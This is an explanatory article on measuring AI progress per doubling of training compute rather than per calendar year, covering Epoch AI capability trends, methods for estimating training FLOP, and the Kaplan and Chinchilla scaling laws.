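# Measuring AI progress by training compute instead of calendar time

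## Two ways to measure AI progress: by date and by training compute

Researchers usually report progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as a yearly rate. They test each year's best models on the same tasks, plot the scores against release dates and measure the slope. They can also plot the scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and measure how much the score rises each time compute doubles. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

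The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that frontier models, the most capable ones at their release, have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The ECI gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 in Epoch AI's table, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

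### Converting years into doublings

If compute grows by a factor g each year, it doubles log₂ g times a year, and one doubling takes 12 / log₂ g months. Fivefold growth is therefore 2.32 doublings a year, or one every 5.2 months. Dividing 14 points by 2.32 doublings gives about 6 ECI points per doubling, or 20 points for a tenfold rise. The answer depends on the growth rate in the denominator:

| Yearly growth in compute | Doublings per year | Months per doubling | ECI points per doubling, at 14 points a year |
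|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.32 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| 4× | 2.00 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 5× | 2.32 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 6× | 2.58 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 per year (90% interval), and this uncertainty alone gives the result a range of 5.4 to 7.0 points.

The choice of period matters more. The 14-point trend starts with the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, while the compute trend starts more than four years earlier. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, which works out to 2.6 points per doubling. Compute also may not have kept growing fivefold during the reasoning period. According to an essay in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's newsletter, capabilities improved over the preceding year "without much training compute growth". If so, the true gain per doubling was above 6 points.

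The word "frontier" also has a different meaning in each rate. The capability frontier consists of the models with record scores, while Epoch AI defines the compute frontier as the five largest training runs at any date. Grok 4 belongs to the compute frontier but never held the ECI record. GPT-5 did hold the record, and OpenAI used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute for it, according to the *Gradient Updates* essay. The figure of 6 points therefore relates two trend lines, and a developer who doubled the compute of one model should not expect a 6-point gain.

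### A doubling at a fixed recipe and a doubling along the frontier

Scaling laws describe what such a developer should expect. They are fitted formulas that relate a model's error or score to its compute, size or data. They are also the reason to count compute in doublings, because each doubling brings a roughly equal gain in capability, at least on measures such as the ECI.

Meta's Llama 3.1 family is close to a controlled experiment on training compute. Meta released three models on the same day in July 2024, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, chose the family because Meta kept the training algorithms constant across sizes. All three models were trained on the same text, so compute rises roughly in proportion to parameters, increasing 51-fold from the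 smallest model to the largest, or 5.7 doublings. Their ECI scores in Epoch AI's table are 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0, an average gain of 2.4 points per doubling, with most of the gain between the two smaller models. This estimate is rough because the 90% interval around the smallest model's score is 17 points wide.

This is the gain when the recipe (the architecture, algorithms and data) stays fixed. Between one frontier model and the next, developers change the recipe as well as the compute. The resulting fall in the compute needed for a given capability is called algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers it in two ways: how much less compute a fixed level of capability takes each year, and how much more capability a fixed amount of compute yields. A gain per doubling along the frontier is the whole rise in capability,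 including the part from better recipes, divided by the number of doublings in compute alone.

Effective compute puts both contributions into one quantity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the increase in raw computation that would have led to the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. If a new recipe halves the compute needed for a given capability, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues write capability as a function of the product A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency multiplier. For a score S that rises evenly with the logarithm of effective compute, this becomes

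S = k + b × log₂(A × C)

Here k is a constant and b is the gain per doubling of C at a fixed recipe. If C doubles c times a year and A doubles a times a year, the score rises by b × (a + c) points a year. The gain per doubling of C along the frontier is then b × (1 + a/c), which equals b only if recipes do not improve.

If efficiency also improved fivefold a year, a figure invented for convenience, effective compute would grow 25-fold a year. Of the 6 points per doubling along the frontier, 3 would come from compute and 3 from recipes. The real split is hard to pin down because the published estimates of algorithmic progress collected in the *Gradient Updates* essay range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that a new recipe brings the same efficiency gain at every scale of compute.

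### Why two steady trends fit equally well

One might hope to settle by statistics which of the two, the date or the compute, capability really follows. The data so far make this difficult. Let t be the number of years since some starting date, and suppose both trends hold exactly:

S = s₀ + 14t

log₂ C = c₀ + 2.32t

The second line can be solved for t, and putting the result into the first gives

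S = s₀ + 6.03 × (log₂ C − c₀)

Changing the labels on the horizontal axis from years to doublings leaves the straight line unchanged. Every model stays at the same distance from the line, so the two versions fit equally well by any measure.

A mixture of the two effects fits the data just as well. Suppose capability rises by p points for each year that passes and by a further q points for each doubling of compute. Any pair of numbers with p + 2.32q = 14 reproduces the data, including 14 points a year and nothing for compute, 6 points per doubling and nothing for time, or 7 points a year and 3 per doubling. Statisticians call this collinearity. Adding more models from the same period does not solve the problem if their compute follows the same trend. Any other quantity that grew at a steady exponential rate, such as spending, would line up with capability in the same way.

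The historical record has been close to this awkward case. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4 to 5 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, close to the fourfold annual growth it had found in 2022. METR, an evaluation organisation, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Whitfill and colleagues plotted the time horizon of OpenAI's models beside the company's total research compute for 2018–2025. On a logarithmic scale, both were approximately straight lines with nearly the same slope.

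The two methods would give different forecasts if the growth rate of training compute changed. Suppose it fell from 5 times a year to 2.5 times, or 1.32 doublings. Over two years, extending the trend by date gives a gain of 28 ECI points, while extending it by compute gives 16. The mixed rule, with 7 points a year and 3 per doubling, gives 22. The 16-point forecast requires algorithmic progress to slow along with compute growth, whereas under the mixed rule algorithmic progress continues at the same yearly rate.

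Among models released at about the same time, those trained with more compute do not always score higher. The Llama 3.1 models came out on the same day, yet their scores differ by almost 14 points, which the date cannot explain. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 also came out together, in May 2025. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and marks both figures as speculative. At the frontier rate, this threefold difference, or 1.6 doublings, would mean a gap of nine or ten ECI points, but the actual gap is 0.7. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released a month apart, and GPT-5 scored higher, 150 against 146.9, with about a fifth of the compute. The news site Transformer mentions one suspected reason in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which is that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had.

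### Who needs the answer

The choice between date and compute matters most to a forecaster if compute growth is about to slow, and there are some signs that it might. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that if runs stop getting longer, the overall trend could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Training compute, which has been growing 5 times a year, can outpace the supply of chips for a while because a developer can put a larger share of its chips into one run, but it cannot do so forever. Assuming that time horizons follow compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to estimate that a slowdown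 would delay the arrival of models that succeed at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033.

People who compare developers often state the gap in months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, for example, puts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. On the fivefold trend, frontier compute grows by about 1.25 doublings in that time. But readers can't tell from the lag alone whether the trailing developers had less compute or a weaker recipe. This matters because more chips would close a gap in compute but might do little about a poor recipe.

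Measured by date, AI progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October of that year. When Epoch AI tested four measures of capability, three showed an acceleration. The fourth, built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, did not, though it had only about a year of earlier data. Capability can rise faster per year because compute is growing faster, even if each doubling of compute adds only as much capability as before. If compute growth stayed the same, each doubling added more, and the explanation must lie in recipes or in how developers use the models. Either explanation could apply to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend by date. Bogaart and colleagues mention the current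 debate over whether AI systems are speeding up AI research, but caution that the score is one data point.

The arguments for measuring progress by date are mostly practical. Governments and companies plan in years, and release dates are public and exact, while outsiders often have to guess at training compute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used remarks about the model's cost to infer between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range of more than three doublings. A trend by date also reflects every source of improvement, including some that training compute doesn't capture. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing part of recent gains to techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it answers.

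One reason to measure progress by compute is that training with more compute improves a model, whereas time by itself does not. Experiments that keep the training recipe fixed can measure the size of the improvement. Compute also depends on budgets, chip supply and electricity, which a forecaster can study separately from capability. If any of these departs from its past trend, the forecaster can use the trend of capability against compute to estimate the effect, although this still requires an assumption about recipes. A trend by date can't be adjusted in this way because it has no variable for the change.

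## Counting the compute that went into a model

Calculating the gain per doubling of compute requires a compute figure for every model in the comparison, and many developers don't publish one. Analysts estimate the missing figures either by counting the operations that training requires or by calculating how many the developer's chips performed. Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to try both methods and compare the results.

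### Parameters and tokens

For a language model, training compute C is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. A text that the developer uses twice counts twice. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide to the arithmetic of language models, derives the 6 from the matrix multiplications inside the model. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Learning from the prediction takes another 4, because the training software computes two sets of derivatives for each layer, one to adjust the layer's own parameters and one to pass back to the layer before it.

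Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N should be the number of active parameters, as in the estimates for open models in *UberWeb* (2026). If a model had 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion were active, using the total would overstate its compute tenfold, or by 3.3 doublings.

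The formula also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it. NVIDIA puts the training compute for Llama 3.1 405B at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. This is 9% more than the formula gives, and would bring the total to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Attention takes a larger share of the compute in small models. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, *UberWeb* lists 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, while *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 9.46 × 10²³, or 31% more. Attention probably accounts for most of the difference.

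### Chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for one another. Meta reports 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 for the 405B model. NVIDIA gives the chip's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and Meta measured a utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 41%, the estimate is

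(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The full range of utilisation gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10 to 25% above the result from parameters and tokens. Attention could explain part of the gap, and chip time lost to breakdowns may explain another part, as Meta's engineers traced 148 interruptions to faulty chips. The two methods agree to within about a third of a doubling.

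An outsider who doesn't know the utilisation has to assume a value. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling in its database of models, gives a typical range of 30 to 50% for large runs, which would put Llama's training compute between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations when it has the information. Only 22 models had utilisation estimates in its analysis of what drives the growth of training compute.

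Simple mistakes can throw off the estimate by a factor of two. The H100's peak speed is twice as high in the 8-bit format FP8 as in BF16, so the analyst has to know which format the developer used. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also warns that some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count them as two.

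For models with less documentation than Llama, the errors are much larger. Epoch AI grades its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, and intends each grade as a 90% interval:

| Grade | Possible error in either direction | In doublings | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 1.6 | The developer reports the inputs, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10× | 3.3 | An important detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous |
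| Speculative | 31× | 5.0 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

The speculative compute estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 differ by a factor of three, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, so comparing the two models gives weak evidence about the effect of extra compute.

### Post-training

Even with perfect records, an analyst would have to decide which operations to count. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, used to account for nearly all of the compute. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, which covers all later training. Leaving out post-training for these models changes the total by about 0.01 doublings.

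Reasoning models changed this because their developers rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the underlying model. At 30%, including it moves a model 0.4 doublings along the compute axis. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that pace, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and leaving it out would understate the total by one doubling.

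Reinforcement learning is also harder to count. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If a developer has the model make ten attempts of equal length at each task and trains only on the best one, it uses 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter for each token in the chosen attempt, more than four times what the usual formula gives. Few outsiders know how many attempts a developer discards. The hardware method doesn't help much, because chips run at low utilisation while a model generates text. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, assume utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article on research spending, but 1 to 10% in its appendix.

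### Teachers and synthetic data

Developers often train a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. The small model then benefits from computation that its own training run doesn't include. *Scaling with Collapse* gives three totals for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Its own training took 1.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the compute used to run the teacher over the training text raises the total to 2.46 × 10²⁴, and also adding the compute used to train the teacher raises it to 5.80 × 10²⁴. The added amounts match the figures for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the calculation appears to treat that model as the teacher. Using the highest total instead of the lowest moves the 12-billion-parameter model by 2.1 doublings on the compute axis, with no change in its test scores.

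Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, leads to the same difficulty. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B to train a smaller model would take 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. That is only 2% of the compute Meta used to train the 405B model, but more than the formula gives for all of the 8B model's pre-training.

Meta used the 405B to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. If an analyst added the 405B's full training compute to each smaller model's total, the 8B would have about the same total as the 405B, and the 70B would have a higher one, at about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This makes little sense when one model is used to improve several others, so it is better to report the 405B's compute separately. The Llama family is also an imperfect experiment on compute, because using the 405B this way probably raised the smaller models' scores. If it did, the family's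 gain of 2.4 ECI points per doubling of compute is an underestimate.

Sometimes the teacher model belongs to another company. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. An outsider would need figures from both companies to count the teacher's compute in such a case.

### Experiments and failed runs

Most of a developer's research computing never goes into a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the runs that produced released models with three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) computing. The rest of that spending pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never release.

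| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the compute of the models each company released about a quarter after the spending. They converted that compute into dollars using assumed utilisation rates and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

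These percentages are imprecise. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI's total comes from investor documents that included a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Z.ai's total covers the computing services it bought but not hardware it owned. Final runs would still be a minority of the total if any of these shares were off by a factor of two.

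Counting all R&D compute toward the released models would raise the compute figures for OpenAI's models from this period by 3.4 doublings, Z.ai's by 3.0 and MiniMax's by 2.1. These are probably upper limits, because they are based on shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations.

The choices discussed so far have effects of very different sizes:

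| What the analyst adds | Example | Shift in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI's first reasoning models | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| Running the teacher | Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 |
| Running and training the teacher | Gemma 3 12B | 2.1 |
| All R&D compute, by spending | MiniMax, Z.ai, OpenAI | 2.1 to 3.4 |

Multiplying every model's compute figure by ten moves each point 3.3 doublings to the right but leaves the gain per doubling unchanged. This gain changes only if the multiplier differs between models, for example because later models had more reinforcement learning or better teacher models. To measure what a larger run does for a model, an analyst should therefore count the final run and its post-training, in the same way for every model. Total R&D compute better measures what it took to develop the model, including the search for a better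 training recipe.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Whether compute went up or down can even depend on how it is counted. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, months before GPT-5. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4.5 "very likely used more training compute". Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern.

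OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of operations. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. At 40% utilisation, those ranges imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The *Gradient Updates* essay estimates that OpenAI used a fifth of Grok 4's compute for GPT-5, which would be roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. On these figures, training compute fell by between 0.3 and 2.5 doublings from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is also uncertain, so the evidence that compute fell is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

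Other clues suggest that GPT-4.5 was very large. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for the model as for GPT-4o, and quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for the run. Tootoonchian's remark also weakens the hardware estimate, because Epoch AI's evidence about cluster size, including satellite images, came from a Microsoft site in Arizona, and chips elsewhere could have contributed.

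Epoch AI's explanation for the drop starts with the new reasoning techniques. Once researchers had found them, tripling post-training compute improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training still used so little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one that cost $200 million to pre-train. The estimate is rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

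OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and got a still better model. Epoch AI, which is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, thinks this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and tasks that take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller one.

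OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and was projected to spend about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. Measured by R&D spending, OpenAI moved forward by about 0.8 doublings along the compute axis, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing so fast from such a small base.

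### Closed models without compute data

People outside OpenAI need a compute figure for GPT-6 to check that prediction, and no developer appears to have published one for any closed frontier model of 2026. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* doesn't give compute for any model from that year, although the institute's full database may contain estimates. The formulas are of little use because closed developers generally keep parameter counts, training tokens and chip-hours secret.

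When such details are scarce, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from test scores. It collects models with known compute, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's scores. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and labels the figure low-precision. Such estimates can help a regulator judge whether a model is likely to exceed a legal threshold, but analysts can't use them to measure the gain per doubling of compute, because the method assumes the relation they want to test. If a developer found a training recipe that worked twice as well, the method would overestimate the compute used. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

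Filling the gaps from the fivefold trend would be no better, because each model's compute would be calculated from its release date. Plotting progress against those values would be equivalent to plotting it against calendar time.

Company totals are a partial substitute. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. For Anthropic, it relies on a press report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, and counts all of that as R&D compute. These totals can be used to index capability to a developer's overall resources, but they don't show how much compute went into a particular model, and OpenAI's budget also pays for serving its users.

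An index of capability per doubling of training compute can therefore use open models with published parameter and token counts, and older closed models with independent evidence about their hardware. It should exclude the 2026 closed models until such evidence appears. This biases the sample, because many of the most capable models are closed, and a slope estimated from the remaining models may not hold for the excluded ones.

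### What to report with a compute figure

Anyone who publishes a compute figure should state the method and its inputs, the training stages it covers, and a range, preferably in doublings so that readers can compare it with the differences between models. Teacher models, synthetic data and experiments should have separate entries, marked as unknown where necessary. The parameter count for a mixture-of-experts model should include only active parameters, and a hardware estimate should state the number format and utilisation. An entry for Llama 3.1 405B might read: "3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training, from 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens; excludes attention, post-training and experiments; a hardware estimate is 10 to 25% higher."

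## What a doubling of compute does to prediction error

The oldest way to measure the effect of extra compute is by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A model with a loss of 2.3 nats typically gave the right token a probability of about 10%, and a model with a loss of 1.9 nats gave it about 15%.

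### Kaplan's law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models on web text. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, and their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Compute spanned eight orders of magnitude, or about 27 doublings. With the best model size for each compute budget, loss followed a power law:

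L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^−0.050 = 0.966, a fall of 3.4%. OpenAI later found almost the same exponent with the much larger GPT-3. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists the GPT-3 exponent as 0.048, which gives a fall of 3.3% per doubling.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it takes the loss towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it would fail at or before about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, where the loss would be near 1.7 nats, though they thought the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Meta used over 40 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

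### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and little on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, a size in the middle of the range worked best. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

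The two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues planned the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, for runs of 130 billion tokens. This made models trained on fewer tokens look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their run length. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and over four times as many tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, while Gopher scored 60.0%. They also changed the optimiser, so the smaller model size and additional data may not explain the whole improvement.

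Before training Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues had also fitted one formula to the final losses of their experimental runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is that from finite training text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants (A is unrelated to the efficiency multiplier in the first section).

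The last two terms together make up the reducible loss, R. Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed budget means D = C/(6N), and

R = A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. R reaches its minimum where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which requires

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best balance, the two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every budget. Solving for N and D gives

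N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting either result back into its term shows how the reducible loss falls with compute:

R ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

### The replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published chart, reading size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. After excluding five outliers, they got different constants. The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded values, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the source file of the Hoffmann paper.

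| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E, in nats | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| α (parameters) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β (tokens) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Fall in reducible loss per doubling | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The original constants were off because the fitting software stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The software also produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published paper made the fit even worse. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, compared with about 70 for the original ones. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 20 for Chinchilla, and their other two analyses supported that ratio. The corrected constants are the better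 choice, although they were fitted to losses read from a colour scale to within about 0.01 nats.

For a balanced run with Chinchilla's compute, the fit with the smaller percentage reduction predicts the larger absolute improvement, because the two fits have different loss floors. The reducible loss is 0.22 nats with the original constants and 0.16 with the corrected ones. The next doubling would remove 0.023 nats in the first case and 0.018 in the second.

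### Why 3.4% and 11.6% are not comparable

Kaplan's 3.4% is a share of the total loss, and the Chinchilla figures are shares of the reducible part. With a floor in the formula, a doubling removes a constant share of the reducible loss but a shrinking share of the total. The corrected constants give these values for balanced runs:

| Compute (FLOP) | Total loss | Reducible loss | Fall from the next doubling, in nats | Fall as a share of total loss |
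|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 1.11 | 0.129 | 4.4% |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 0.49 | 0.057 | 2.5% |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.21 | 0.025 | 1.2% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.6% |

The last two rows extend the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to. At about 10²⁰ FLOP, a doubling of compute lowers total loss by 3.4%, the same as Kaplan's figure. The exact match is partly luck, since the two groups used different text and tokenisers, but it shows that the laws can agree over part of their range and still diverge for large models. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Kaplan's law gives a total loss of 1.5 nats, which is below both Chinchilla floors and below the 1.7 nats at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail.

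### What must stay the same

The drop in loss per doubling of compute applies to a series of runs with the same recipe and the same kind of text, in which the developer retunes settings such as the learning rate for each model size. The runs must also balance parameters and tokens well, though the balance need not be exact. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

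Larger departures from balanced growth in parameters and tokens waste more compute. If a developer started from a balanced model and put ten doublings of compute into parameters alone, 53% of the reducible loss would remain under the corrected constants, compared with 29% if parameters and tokens had grown together. By the same formula, a balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

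Meta's Llama 3.1 family is unbalanced in the opposite direction, with few parameters relative to its training text. The models share a training text of about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 2,000 per parameter for the 8B model and about 39 for the 405B. A developer may accept this imbalance because a smaller model is cheaper to run. All the extra compute in the larger models goes into parameters, which the smallest model lacks most. Extrapolated far outside its range, the corrected formula gives a fall in reducible loss of 17% per doubling from the 8B to the 70B and 15% from the 70B to the 405B, compared with 11.6% for balanced runs. The family's gain of 2.4 ECI points per doubling may therefore overstate the gain from balanced scaling, though Meta's use of the 405B to improve the smaller models probably lowers the estimate.

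Repeated text also weakens the law, because a model learns less from a second pass over a text than from new text. Hoffmann and colleagues analyzed training runs that made less than one pass through the data, so their D counts only new tokens. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) presents a formula that covers up to 64 passes. When the researchers refitted it using only models of 14 and 30 million parameters, its typical error on models 2 to 20 times larger was about 8% of the loss. The paper treats this as a successful extrapolation, and it may be accurate enough for deciding how much data to collect. It is not accurate enough to measure the effect of a single doubling, which changes the loss by only a few percent.

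A new recipe can lower the loss at every scale by a similar factor, or it can change the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Doubling compute therefore lowered the Transformer's loss more than the LSTM's. Removing several later improvements from the Transformer hardly changed the exponent. All of these models were tiny, with fewer than 30 million parameters.

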